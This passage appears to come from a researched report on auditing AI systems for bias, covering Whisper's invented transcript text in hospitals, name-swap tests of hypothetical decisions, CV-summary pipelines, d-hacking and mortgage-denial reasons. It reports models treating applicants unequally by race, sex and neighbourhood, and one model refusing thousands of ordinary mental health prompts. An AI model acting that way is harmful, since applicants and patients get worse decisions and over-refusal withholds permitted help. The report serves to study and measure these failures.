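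Koenecke and colleagues suspected that long pauses cause much of the problem. Silence or background noise took up 41% of the audio from people with aphasia and 15% of the rest. In their statistical model, a difference of this size raises the odds of invented text by about 28%. Having aphasia was associated with a further 44% increase in the odds, although this was not significant at the 5% level. Pauses probably matter but may explain only part of the gap. A tester who generated audio with text-to-speech software could easily leave such pauses out.

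The standard measure of transcription accuracy, word error rate, can hide invented text. It is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. If Whisper transcribed 100 sentences of equal length perfectly but invented one more of the same length, its word error rate would be only 1%. A false statement about a patient's health would count the same as a few dozen trivial errors. In a follow-up, Mei, Choi and colleagues warn that auditors can also hide differences by using only one method of standardising text before counting errors.

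In December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, only 12 of the 187 segments still produced invented text. Nine of the 12 came from people with aphasia, so the remaining errors may have been more unequal than before, but there are too few to be sure. Koenecke and colleagues found no invented text when they ran the same 187 segments through systems from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies. That comparison favours Whisper's competitors, because the researchers had picked the segments on which Whisper failed, and the other systems might have failed on different ones.

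The study provides little evidence about race because only 27 of its 437 participants were African American. Koenecke and colleagues cite earlier evidence that speech recognition works less well for speakers of African American English. In their own data, the odds of invented text for African American speakers could be anywhere from about a third of the odds for white speakers to more than double, so the result does not show that Whisper treats the groups equally.

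### Whisper in hospitals

Hospitals adopted Whisper despite the warning. In an Associated Press investigation, *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things*, Burke and Schellmann (2024) reported that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a tool based on Whisper. Nabla, which built the tool, had trained the model further on medical language and estimated that the tool had transcribed 7 million visits.

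Microsoft's *openai-whisper-large*, a model catalogue entry last updated in April 2025, advises using Whisper "with caution in high-risk domains", whereas OpenAI had recommended against such use altogether. A hospital that read only the catalogue could conclude that careful use was acceptable.

Nobody outside Nabla can easily find out how often its tool invented text, or for which patients. The company told Burke and Schellmann that it erases the original audio for data safety reasons, which removes the only complete record of what the patient said. Doctors have to edit and approve the notes, and they may catch some errors while they still remember the appointment. The 1.4% rate from the aphasia study does not apply to these visits, because the model, the recordings and the speakers all differed.

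Other users gave Burke and Schellmann much higher figures. One researcher found invented text in eight of every ten transcripts of public meetings that he inspected. The difference from the aphasia study is partly due to length, because a meeting is much longer than a sentence. If each ten-second segment has a 1.4% chance of containing invented text, independently of the others, a ten-minute recording has a 57% chance of containing some.

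### When the data exist

Obermeyer and colleagues published their results in 2019, using records from 2013 to 2015, when the hospital was already running its programme. They could measure the harm because it had already happened. A developer has no such outcome data for a use that nobody has tried.

Existing records can sometimes be used to test a system before it goes into use. Koenecke and colleagues tested a transcriber on the aphasia interviews, which researchers had collected to study language. A hospital can likewise use the X-ray archives to test a model on other hospitals' patients before relying on it for its own. But the archives must record the relevant patient groups, and only two of the six that Yang and colleagues used included race.

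For a use without such records, a tester has to invent cases. That takes hours rather than years and harms no one, but invented cases contain only the differences the tester thinks to include. A tester inventing patients could vary their race and illnesses but never think to give equally ill patients different medical costs.

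## Testing many hypothetical decisions at once

A developer that cannot predict how people will use its model can still invent many uses and test them all. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), Tamkin, Askell and colleagues did this at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They had a language model write decisions that people might ask a model to make, then ran a name-swap audit on all of them.

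### From 96 topics to 9,450 questions

The method has four steps:

1. The researchers gave a language model examples of decisions about a single person, such as whether to grant bail or offer a job, and asked it for more. After several rounds they had 96 topics.
2. For each topic, the model wrote a template, a paragraph about a person that ends in a yes-or-no question and has blanks for age, race and gender. The paragraph had to lean towards "yes" but include some reasons for "no", and "yes" had to be the better answer for the person. The researchers read all 96 templates and kept 70. Among others, they dropped templates about children, because filling in the blanks could have produced a 90-year-old child.
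3. A language model filled the blanks with every combination of nine ages (20 to 100), three genders (male, female and non-binary) and five races (white, Black, Asian, Hispanic and Native American). That makes 9 × 3 × 5 = 135 versions of each template, and 135 × 70 = 9,450 questions. In a second set, names and pronouns conveyed race and gender.
4. The model under test answered each question, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to "yes".

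The decisions include granting parole, approving a mortgage, ordering a medical test, refunding a customer and going on a date.

### The discrimination score

Let p be the probability of "yes", rescaled so that "yes" and "no" add up to 1. The researchers converted p to log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 when p = 0.5 and about 2.2 when p = 0.9. The discrimination score for an attribute, such as being female, is the average change in log odds associated with that attribute, compared with a baseline of a 60-year-old white man. A positive score means the model favours the group with that attribute.

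A score of +1.0 multiplies the odds of "yes" by e, or about 2.72. This raises a baseline probability of 0.50 to 0.73, but a baseline of 0.90 only to 0.96. If these probabilities are treated as selection rates, 0.50 and 0.73 have a ratio of 0.68, which fails the four-fifths rule, while 0.90 and 0.96 have a ratio of 0.94, which passes.

Tamkin and colleagues chose log odds because when a model nearly always answers "yes", the probabilities can differ only slightly, which would hide bias. But a large score may correspond to very few changed decisions, especially since the templates tend to elicit "yes".

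To separate a general preference from one that affects a particular decision, the researchers fitted a regression:

y = Xβ + Zu + ε.

Here y holds the log odds for all the questions, and X and Z record which attributes and decisions each question involves. β holds the average effects of the attributes, u holds each decision's departures from those averages, and ε is the unexplained remainder.

Suppose the difference between Black and white applicants is +0.9 for visas, +0.5 for loans and −0.2 for parole, where a positive number favours Black applicants. The average is +0.4, and the three results differ from it by +0.5, +0.1 and −0.6. A developer who reported only the average would miss that the model disfavours Black prisoners who apply for parole. However, most kinds of decision have only one template, so a result like the one for parole may come from the details of a single paragraph and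 not from parole decisions in general.

### Results for Claude 2

In 2023, Claude 2.0 favoured women and non-binary people over men, and every other race over white people. It disfavoured people over 60. The effects of race were much smaller when names conveyed it, and the effect for Black people was no longer statistically significant. The choice of names may partly explain this, because human raters matched only 58% of the Black names to the intended race.

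The direction of these effects was mostly the same across decisions. It also survived six rewrites of the templates, although emotional wording made the effects larger and a formal bulleted list made them smaller. Adding a statement that discrimination was illegal, or that the model should ignore demographic details, cut the average score to about 0.15. The new answers still had a correlation of about 0.92 with the old ones, so the model was not simply giving everyone the same answer. (Such instructions have since failed in tests with more realistic hiring material.)

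Claude 2 is long out of date, so these results are weak evidence about current models. Tamkin and colleagues also warned that a good score would not be enough to justify using a model for high-risk decisions.

### Faults in the questions

The researchers had asked people to rate the quality of the questions, and the average rating was 4.76 out of 5. But the 405 ratings covered only 135 questions, which came from 29 of the 70 templates. *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025), which translated the questions into Dutch, overstates this check by describing the 405 ratings as "405 human evaluators".

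Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, reviewed all 70 scenarios and excluded five. In two of them, about blocking someone's calls and permanently suspending someone's account, "yes" harms the person. A third gives the gender of a counsellor but the race of the patient. The other two, about whether to co-sign a stranger's mortgage and whether a figure-skating judge should change a score after its release, make little sense.

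Two reversed questions hardly affect the average. If a model's log odds of "yes" were 0.5 higher for one group in all 70 scenarios, the reported score would be 0.50 instead of the correct 0.47. But for a company that wants to use the model to suspend accounts, the result would have the wrong sign.

The third step caused a more serious fault. The language model that filled in the blanks was also allowed to fix grammar and flow, but it made other changes too. Christian and Mazor grouped questions that should have differed only in race and found other differences in 91% of the groups. In a scenario about joining the army, a 60-year-old white woman is "elderly" and a 60-year-old Black woman is "young". The race score therefore mixes the tendencies of the model being tested with those of the model that filled in the blanks.

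The ages also caused problems. One scenario has a 20-year-old retired schoolteacher, and another has a candidate with 100 years of experience. The army has legal age limits, so a model is right to reject a 100-year-old recruit, but the method counts this as age discrimination. Christian and Mazor could not separate legitimate from illegitimate uses of age, so they dropped age altogether.

To remedy this, Christian and Mazor wrote each scenario once and had a program insert the words for race and gender. With 65 scenarios, two genders and four races, this gives 520 questions, plus 65 that mention neither. They tested GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model, and race and gender still systematically affected both models' answers. The faults therefore do not account for every effect found with these scenarios. They did not rerun Claude 2, so nobody knows how much of its scores came from stray wording.

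The questions without race or gender provide a second test. Adding these details moved the log odds by an average of 1.34 for Qwen and 3.85 for GPT-4.1, in either direction. An instruction to ignore race and gender reduced the differences between groups, but it moved the answers further from those the models gave when they did not have the information (2.49 for Qwen and 4.64 for GPT-4.1). A model can treat groups more equally on average and still make worse decisions about individuals. Showing the model the answer that a fresh copy had given to the question without race or gender worked better.

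### Telling bias from sensitivity to wording

Language models can change their answers after almost any edit, so a changed answer is not proof of bias. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of them. When they paraphrased one sentence and left the gender alone, the model changed its answer on 14.1%. The difference is not statistically significant.

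One recommendation is to compare every name swap with a harmless paraphrase that changes about as many words. A reanalysis of an earlier medical study using this method found that only 5 of 120 tests were significant, when chance alone would produce about 6 at the usual 5% level. The method still detected gender bias when models predicted people's occupations from biographies.

The problem is worst for tests that count changed answers, because every random change adds to the count. In an average such as the discrimination score, random changes in opposite directions tend to cancel out. Averaging does not help if the wording differs systematically between groups, as it did in the army scenario.

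Comparing how often different kinds of edit change decisions can make each count easier to interpret. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) covers ten kinds of high-stakes decision and reports that demographic details changed 2.2% of decisions, while cues about authority changed 5.8%.

### Fewer uses, with real tasks

Hypothetical decisions have no correct answers, so they can show that a model treats two people differently but not that it makes more mistakes about one group. *HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) instead combines 12 existing datasets from nine areas of use. Some were already bias tests, and the team added details such as gender and ethnicity to others.

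Each model gets a fairness score s between 0 and 1 on each dataset d. The overall score weights the datasets by how much harm bias could do:

HALF = 100 × Σ_d w_d s_d / Σ_d w_d.

The weight w is 3 for severe harm (medicine, law, recruitment and mental health), 2 for moderate harm (education, recommendations and translation) and 1 for mild harm (news summaries and general chatbots). These weights are value judgements, and the team advises users to set their own. For example, translation used in a hospital would belong in the severe category.

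None of the eight models was fair in every area, and each scored below 0.4 on at least one dataset. The table gives some of the results.

| Model | Recruitment | Law | Education | Overall (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 60.7 |
| o4-mini | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.68 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 47.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 44.2 |

Across the eight models, the published fairness scores for recruitment and law have a rank correlation of −0.92. A deployer who picked a model for legal work by its fairness in recruitment would have chosen one of the two least fair models for that work. The correlation is negative partly because the three small Llama models were bad at the legal task, scoring between 12% and 25% on a standard measure of accuracy, against 46% to 60% for the models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A model that gets most cases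 wrong is likely to be about equally wrong for every group.

Weighting by harm changes the ranking little in Mekky and colleagues' figures, although they report a substantial change. They give Claude Sonnet 4 an unweighted score of 76.3, but its 12 dataset scores average 60.9. With correct averages, the weights only swap the second- and third-ranked models and the last two.

The fairness scores also measure different things. One medical dataset tests whether a model falls for cognitive biases, which doesn't directly involve protected groups. On a mental health dataset, Llama 3.2 3B refused to answer more than 6,200 prompts, which lowered its fairness score. Refusals are unfair if one group receives them more often, and words such as "teenager" did trigger them. But a deployer would need to know whether a low score came from refusals or from biased answers.

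### Varied wording as a stand-in for coverage

Programmers can measure how much of a program their tests have run, but fairness testing has no equivalent measure. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Parziale, Catolino and colleagues, 2025) proposes using the variety of words in the test prompts as a substitute. Its framework, CAFFE, starts from 1,508 pairs of sentences about stereotypes and reduces each pair to a topic, such as emotional sensitivity, and two groups, such as gay men and straight men. A language model then writes matched prompts about the two groups for four purposes, including asking a question and requesting a recommendation.

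The team kept adding prompts until three in a row added almost no variety. Twelve pairs were enough for most stereotypes, which gives a total of 72,384 pairs (1,508 × 4 × 12). *SCOPE* (2026), a similar public dataset, has 120,640 pairs.

Varying the wording of a question can keep a result from depending on one phrase, but it does not cover more uses. For example, a test that asks about emotional sensitivity in twelve ways still includes no questions about loans or diagnoses.

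CAFFE marks a pair as unfair when the model's two answers score below 0.9 for similarity, where 1 means identical. Between 75% and 93% of pairs failed under the team's chosen similarity measure, depending on the model, but fewer than 10% failed under a BERT-based measure. Parziale and colleagues chose the first measure because it flagged the most pairs, though they had no independent way of knowing which pairs were really unfair. In one of their examples, the two questions are how emotional sensitivity affects the lives of gay men and how it affects the lives of straight men. Good answers to these could well differ. Comparing each pair with the model's answers to one question worded two ways would show how much of the difference was ordinary variation.

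### The cost of covering more

The 9,450 questions use one format, one way of signalling identity and one language. Suppose a developer wants four formats (a yes-or-no answer, a score, a ranking and a written assessment), five ways of signalling identity (a plain statement, a name, a pronoun, membership of a club and a dialect) and ten languages. That makes

9,450 × 4 × 5 × 10 = 1,890,000 questions.

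Each further attribute multiplies the total. Tamkin and colleagues left out religion and health, among others. Adding disability as a yes-or-no attribute would double the total to 3.78 million, and then adding five religions would bring it to 18.9 million.

The main obstacle may be checking the questions rather than computing the answers. If the model writes 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning for each of the 1.89 million questions, at an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, the answers cost $18,900. Christian and Mazor estimate that one researcher can read 70 templates in under two hours. Writing those templates in four formats and ten languages would produce 2,800, which would take up to 80 hours to read at that rate and require readers of all ten languages.

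Translating the templates also involves adapting their content. For its Dutch version, *Discrimination by LLMs* replaced American references, such as the State Department, and added minority groups from the Netherlands. A person then checked each translated template.

A developer can estimate an average effect from a random sample of questions. Suppose the log odds vary between questions with a standard deviation of 2, and the developer draws 20,000 questions, 4,000 for each of five races. The standard error of the difference between two races is then 2 × √(2/4,000), or about 0.04. But someone who wants to use the model for parole decisions in Portuguese needs the difference for that decision in that language. The sample has only about 29 questions for each decision in each language, or 6 per race, which raises the standard error to about 1.2.

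### Choosing the most informative questions

Active auditing reduces the number of questions by using the answers so far to choose the next ones. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, developed a version for models that an auditor can query but not inspect. It measures the gap between two groups in AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case (such as a hateful comment) a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. The audit works as follows:

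1. The auditor collects texts for which the correct answers and the groups are known, and sends a small sample to the model.
2. The auditor trains two small stand-in models. Both must roughly reproduce the scores received so far, but one makes the gap between the groups as large as possible and the other makes it as small as possible.
3. The two gaps give a range for the true one. If the range is narrow enough, the audit ends.
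4. Otherwise, the auditor sends the model the texts on which the stand-ins disagree most, and returns to step 2.

For example, if the stand-ins give gaps of 0.02 and 0.12, the estimate is 0.07, give or take 0.05. Querying texts on which the stand-ins agree would do little to narrow this range, so the auditor skips them.

The table shows how many queries the method needed on average, compared with random sampling that balanced the groups.

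| Task | Target error | Active auditing | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech detection | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Hate speech detection | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| Occupations from biographies | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| Occupations from biographies | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The largest saving, a factor of 41, came from a hate speech model that the researchers had deliberately made very biased, with a gap of about 0.14. The biographies are a more realistic test because they used an unaltered GPT-4.1-mini. Its gaps were only 0.02 to 0.045, so an error of 0.05 would be too large to show whether there was a gap. At the useful level of precision, the saving was a factor of five. Retraining the stand-ins in every round takes a lot of computing, which offsets some of the saving.

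Active auditing reduces the work of testing a use that the auditor already has in mind. It requires a pool of texts with correct answers, and Hartmann and colleagues had about 50,000 for each task. The 70 invented decisions have no correct answers, so an auditor would have to choose another measure to apply this version to them.

A related method searches for characteristics that nobody thought to test. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, start with a set of cases from one task, such as loan applications. A language model generates characteristics that might affect the decision, and the method varies each one in a small sample, then in larger ones, with rules for stopping early. It also corrects for the number of tests, since testing 100 irrelevant characteristics at the 5% level would otherwise produce about five false positives. Across seven models and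 three tasks (hiring, loans and university admissions), it found effects of Spanish fluency, English proficiency and formal writing, as well as known effects of race and gender. Spanish fluency can be a job qualification but also a proxy for ethnicity, so someone still has to judge whether each effect is unfair. The tester also has to choose which task to test.

### Whether the list matches real uses

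Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that having a model write the questions may bias which applications they cover. Their instructions also narrowed the range, because the examples they gave the model came from finance, law, careers and education, and every question had to concern one adult and have a yes-or-no answer. The 70 questions describe 60 different kinds of decision. Two are about going on a date and one is about minting an NFT, but none is about promoting or dismissing an employee.

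Companies already use models in ways that do not fit this format. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) tests 18 models that score call-centre workers from transcripts of their calls. The 3,000 real transcripts are each far longer than a paragraph, and the models score people who already have the job. None of the 70 decisions on the list resembles this. Yes-or-no questions are also unlike the work of an agent, a model that carries out a task in many steps.

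Newer lists are longer, but a long and varied list can still leave out kinds of decisions. For their 697 scenarios, Bhargava and colleagues steered the model towards different situations within each area, so that education includes grade appeals as well as admissions. The average similarity in meaning between pairs of scenarios was low (0.37 to 0.56, where 1 is the maximum). This shows that the model did not write the same scenario over and over, but it cannot show whether a kind of decision is missing.

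A random sample of real uses would support a much stronger conclusion than a list written by a model. If a developer drew 70 uses at random from everything people do with a model and found no discrimination in any of them, it could be 95% confident that the model discriminates in no more than about 4% of uses (1 − 0.05^(1/70) = 0.042). This calculation does not apply to a model-written list, however long, because the list may leave out the uses in which discrimination occurs.

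Developers that keep records of how customers use their models could draw such a sample, or at least check an invented list against the records. Either method would have identified the call centres. For uses that have not yet begun, a developer still needs a model, or a team with tools for imagining uses, to come up with them.

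## Experiments on systems built around a model

In each of Tamkin and colleagues' hypothetical decisions, the model answers yes or no. Many deployers use a model for only part of a decision, for example to summarise a CV before a manager reads it. The model can then affect who gets the job even though the manager makes the decision. Researchers have built small versions of such systems to see whether a model that passes an ordinary fairness test can still lead to unequal results.

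### Similar summaries, different interview rates

In one of four case studies, Zollo and colleagues simulated an employer whose hiring manager reads short summaries instead of full CVs. They had GPT-4o write 250 CVs without names for a social work job in New York. They then made four copies of each CV, one each with a stereotypically white, Black, Asian and Hispanic name, for a total of 1,000. Five small models, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, summarised all of them.

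ROUGE, a common test of summaries, measures how much of the wording of a reference text a summary reproduces. Here the references came from a much larger model, Llama-3-70B. All five models looked fair by this measure, since their scores differed by no more than 0.02 between groups. Llama-2-7B had the highest average score, so an employer might well have chosen it.

Llama-3-70B, in the role of hiring manager, then scored each candidate from 1 to 10 based on the summary, and anyone with at least 9 got an interview. With Llama-2-7B's summaries, the interview rate for white candidates was about 5 percentage points higher than for Black or Hispanic candidates with the same CVs. With Gemma-2-2B's summaries, the largest gap between groups was less than 2 points.

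ROUGE can miss such a difference because it gives every word the same weight. Suppose the reference is "An experienced social worker who coordinated support for homeless families". A summary that replaces "experienced" with "outstanding" and one that replaces it with "adequate" each match nine of the ten words, so they get the same score, but a manager would read them very differently.

The simulated manager received the candidates' names, so the gap might have come from the manager rather than the summaries. To check, Zollo and colleagues had Llama-2-7B summarise the CVs without names, then added the names before passing the summaries to the manager. Interview rates then ranged from 36.4% to 38.4%, a gap of 2.0 points, compared with 5.2 points when Llama-2-7B received the names. Taken at face value, this means the summaries caused about three-fifths of the gap.

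However, both gaps could be largely due to chance. If four separate groups of 250 candidates all had a true interview rate of 37%, the highest and lowest observed rates would still differ by about 6 points on average. Using the same CVs for every group reduces this variation, but Zollo and colleagues do not report by how much or give a significance test. They describe the experiment as a plausible scenario, not a faithful simulation of hiring. The summarisers were also small even for 2024, and a human manager might react differently to the same text.

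### Measures that fit the job

Zollo and colleagues also looked for measures the employer could have used to detect the problem in advance. They compared summaries across groups for length, positive wording, and words that suggest qualities important in a social worker, such as "compassionate" for emotional intelligence and "punctual" for reliability. Gemma-2-2B did better than Llama-2-7B on every measure. With these results, an employer could have identified Gemma-2-2B as a less discriminatory alternative, which matters in a disparate-impact claim.

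In one example of what the measures detect, Qwen2-7B wrote summaries of the same CV under two names. The summary for John Harris was 1,009 characters long, had a sentiment score of 0.81 and called the candidate "compassionate". The summary for Diego Hernandez was 733 characters long, had a sentiment score of 0.68 and contained no word from the emotional intelligence list. Only John Harris got an interview, although Diego Hernandez's summary had the better ROUGE score (0.42 against 0.33).

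With only five models, the agreement between these measures and the interview gaps could be a coincidence. The keywords also suit only one job, and an employer hiring accountants would need others. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used measures that depend less on the job, including reading ease, reading time and how positive or subjective the text is. It checked these against the preferences of human resources staff and found them a good proxy for those preferences. A developer could run such measures on summaries for many jobs, but they would miss differences in a quality that only one job requires.

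### Unstable scores without a disadvantaged group

Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern in a much larger experiment, reported in *Bias in the Tails*. They had four models write nearly a million summaries of 1,073 synthetic CVs, under names from eight groups defined by race and sex. Each summary had three factual sentences and a fourth that assessed how well the applicant suited a particular job. They instructed the models not to reveal sensitive attributes.

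The facts stayed largely the same whatever the applicant's name, but the assessments sometimes changed. For example, when Llama-3.1-8B assessed the same applicant for a chief executive's job under two names, it mentioned "the ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's name and "staff management" under a Black man's. The second phrase sounds more like something the applicant had already done.

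Nghiem and colleagues then had two models score applicants' fit with the job from 1 to 10, based on the whole CV, only the assessment, or the full summary. The table gives the share of CVs whose scores differed by at least 2 points across the eight names when Gemma-9B wrote the summaries.

| What the judge read | GPT-4o-mini as judge | Gemma-9B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Whole CV | 5.4% | 8.1% |
| Assessment only | 14.0% | 20.6% |
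| Full summary | 5.9% | 8.3% |

Some groups consistently scored higher than others when the judges read whole CVs. When the judges read only the assessments, these differences vanished or became negligible, but the scores of individual CVs varied more. An audit comparing group averages would therefore have passed the assessments, even though a different name could keep an applicant from getting an interview.

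One likely reason for the lack of group differences is that the judges no longer saw the names. The summaries never included a surname, and 99.6% left out the first name. Zollo and colleagues tested nearly the reverse, showing names to the manager but not to the summariser. The comparison suggests that a summariser can be sensitive to names without consistently disadvantaging one group, though the two studies used different models and jobs.

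Much of the instability also had little to do with names. Nghiem and colleagues found that in 72% to 88% of the cases where a new name caused an unusually large change in the assessment, rerunning the model with the same name did too. An employer could rerun the model to find unreliable assessments and have a person review them, without knowing any applicant's race or sex.

For most CVs, adding the factual sentences made the scores about as stable as they were when the judge read the whole CV. The exception was the tenth of CVs whose assessments varied most in how much initiative they credited to the applicant. Of these, 15.2% still had scores at least 2 points apart when the judge read the full summary, compared with 7.2% when the judge read the CV.

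### Several stages in a row

An employer with thousands of applicants may use one model to select the CVs closest to the job advertisement, then another to summarise them. Seshadri and colleagues tested both stages. In the selection stage, changing the race or sex suggested by a first name moved, on average, 46% of the top five CVs out of the top five.

Most of this was probably general instability, because swapping one name for another from the same group had a similar effect. One model, mistral-embed, dropped 73% of its top five CVs when the researchers replaced line breaks with spaces. But changing a man's name to a woman's removed 63% of that model's top five, while the opposite change removed only 28%. Random instability would affect both about equally. The other three models were more sensitive to changes from women's names to men's, so a result for one model is weak evidence about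 another.

The summaries showed fewer differences. Up to 20% of the statistical tests for race found a significant difference between groups, compared with 3% for sex. Seshadri and colleagues combine the two stages into a worst case in which about 70% of candidates drop out at selection and 20% of the rest get less favourable summaries. But the 20% is a share of statistical tests, not candidates, so the experiment does not show how many people would get a worse summary.

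Small gaps can compound across stages. Suppose the selection stage passes 50% of group A and 45% of group B, a ratio of 0.90. The manager then interviews 40% of the remaining candidates in group A and 35.2% of those in group B, a ratio of 0.88. Both stages meet the four-fifths rule, but the overall process fails it because 20% of group A and 15.8% of group B get an interview, a ratio of 0.79.

### Attackers, conversations and settings

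The other three case studies by Zollo and colleagues show that changing the test conditions can reverse the ranking of models or create a new gap. One concerns red teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful answers. Human testers are expensive, so developers often have a language model write the attacks. The researchers had seven models each write 1,000 hostile questions about women and put the questions to four chatbots. They counted an attack as successful if an automatic classifier gave any sentence in the reply a toxicity score of at least 0.2.

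Llama-3-8B appeared to offer the weakest protection of the four chatbots across the seven sets of attacks, but it looked the least biased when Mistral-7B wrote the questions. A developer who used only Mistral-7B as the attacker would have picked the chatbot that appeared worst overall. The test does not show how often ordinary users would see abuse, because the prompt told the chatbots that they could be negative, and some questions contained odd phrases such as "women people". The suggested remedy is to use several attackers and publish the prompts.

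In the next case study, the researchers put hostile questions about gay people to two sizes of Gemma-2. They asked each question either on its own or after one, three or five exchanges about school mathematics or health. The 2-billion-parameter model looked more biased than the 9-billion-parameter one on single questions, but the larger model was consistently more biased in conversations. A school that chose a tutoring model by its answers to single questions could therefore have picked the one that was more biased in conversation.

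Part of this reversal may come from how the researchers built the conversations. The larger model had written all the earlier answers, so only the smaller model had to continue from answers it had not written. The earlier exchanges were also unrelated to the hostile question. A fairer comparison would have each model write its own side of the conversation.

The last case study tests a setting that users can change, the "guidance scale" of the image generator Stable Diffusion 3. Raising it makes images less varied. The researchers generated 128 pictures each of white, Black, Asian and Hispanic women at various settings and had a classifier score how sexualised the pictures were. At a setting of 3, the four groups had similar scores. From 7 upwards, the Hispanic women's scores were far higher, while the others changed little.

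The classifier might itself be more likely to flag pictures of Hispanic women, but a constant bias should also have appeared at the lowest setting. A developer who tested only at 3 would have found almost no difference, yet a user could create one by moving a slider. Testing the whole range is easy for one setting, but the number of combinations grows quickly as settings are added, reaching 7,776 for five settings with six values each.

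### D-hacking

A fairness test can be run in many defensible ways, so a developer can usually find one in which its model looks fair. *D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024) calls this d-hacking, after p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes a deliberate version, in which a company leaves out a protected attribute or reports only the fairness measures that its model passes.

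Black and colleagues demonstrated d-hacking with mortgage data from Boston. They trained four kinds of model, each with a method for reducing the difference in selection rates between men and women. They did this ten times, each time randomly splitting the data into a training set and a test set. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, was the least fair on average, with a gap of 20.1 percentage points, while the others averaged between 9.0 and 10.6. But on one of the ten splits, logistic regression had a gap of only 6.7 points, the smallest of the four. A developer who had used only that split would have honestly reported logistic regression as the fairest model.

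The problem grows with the number of tests. Suppose a model's true gap is 5 points, and a developer runs ten equally reasonable tests, each with an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The smallest of the ten results will be about 1.9 points on average (5 − 1.54 × 2). The test that produced it is sound, so an outsider who sees only that result cannot tell that the developer picked it from ten.

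Black and colleagues recommend that developers register their fairness tests in advance, document every analysis they run, and let deployers test the model on their own data. They point out that US courts have long expected people who sue for discrimination to show that a disparity is not due to chance. In their view, a company that claims its model is fair should face similar scrutiny.

Registration prevents a developer from choosing the most flattering result afterwards, but the registered test may still be a poor guide to a new use. In a second experiment, Black and colleagues trained and tested the models on mortgage data from urban Boston, where a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) had the smallest gap, 1.0 point. In a more rural area nearby, its gap was 5.9 points, while another model with a gap of 1.1 points in Boston had a gap of only 2.7 points.

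### Agents that ask for more information

An agent can treat people unequally before it makes a decision, for example by asking Black borrowers for extra documents and approving white borrowers without them. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, built a benchmark that records such requests. It uses invented profiles for hiring, lending and medical triage, each under six names that suggest a race (white, Black or Hispanic) and a sex. The model decides in one of four ways:

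- directly;
- after reasoning step by step;
- after imagining a debate between a supporter and a sceptic;
- with the option of asking for one more piece of information.

In 7,909 decisions from three Claude models and Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers found no significant group differences in requests for information. In hiring, Claude Haiku asked for more information about 16.7% of Black women, 13.3% of Black men, 10.0% of white men and 8.3% of each of the other three groups (p = 0.78). Each figure comes from only 60 calls, and the 95% interval for Black women runs from 9% to 28%. The experiment therefore cannot rule out that the model asks about Black women twice as often as about white women.

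Group differences in the decisions were small. Of 34 combinations of model, task and way of deciding, four showed significant group differences in scores after correction for multiple tests. All four were in hiring, and white men's names scored lowest in each, 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100 below the highest-scoring group. In one, Claude Sonnet advanced 50.0% of white men and 64.6% of Black women, a ratio of 0.77, which fails the four-fifths rule. The test used only 24 invented profiles, so this result is a reason to test further but not strong evidence about real hiring.

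An earlier draft of the same study had reported a large disparity, which turned out to be a statistical mistake. Morla and colleagues had compared the spread between six groups with the difference between two runs on identical input. Even if names have no effect, the highest and lowest of six scores are further apart than two scores are. If R_k is the range of k scores and the random variation is bell-shaped with standard deviation σ, then

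E[R_6] / E[R_2] = 2.534σ / 1.128σ ≈ 2.25.

The draft had reported a ratio of about 2.4. After the researchers corrected the mismatch, the median ratio was 0.88 in the cases where they could reliably estimate the random variation, so the groups usually differed no more than repeated runs would. Nearly all of the apparent disparity had therefore come from the mismatch.

The benchmark is still far from reproducing a working agent. Each decision is a single call to the model, and a model that requests information receives none and must decide anyway. The benchmark therefore cannot test what happens if an applicant takes a week to find an extra document, or gives up.

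### Equal denials with unequal reasons

A system can also refuse two groups equally often but give one of them less useful reasons. Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) found this in *Hidden in the Reasons*, an audit of mortgage decisions. They took 8,373 real applications that US lenders had denied, all from neighbourhoods with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. They then made a second version of each, with the same income, loan and debts, but in a mostly white neighbourhood of the same metropolitan area with a similar average income. Four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters approved or denied each version and chose reasons for each denial from the nine standard codes that lenders report.

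Three of the models denied the minority-area versions more often. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of the original versions and 34.0% of the white-area versions. Mistral-7B's average gap was only 0.6 percentage points, and the difference was significant in only 2 of 15 combinations of state and group.

However, among applications that Mistral-7B denied in both versions, the minority-area version received significantly more reasons for denial in 12 of the 15 combinations. For Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, the minority-area version received an average of 3.47 reasons, compared with 2.56 for the white-area version. In that group, the model gave "Other" as a reason in 51.3% of minority-area denials and 7.7% of white-area ones. Applicants can pay off some debt before reapplying if they learn that their debts are too high, but they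 cannot tell from "Other" what to fix or dispute. US lending rules require lenders to state specific reasons.

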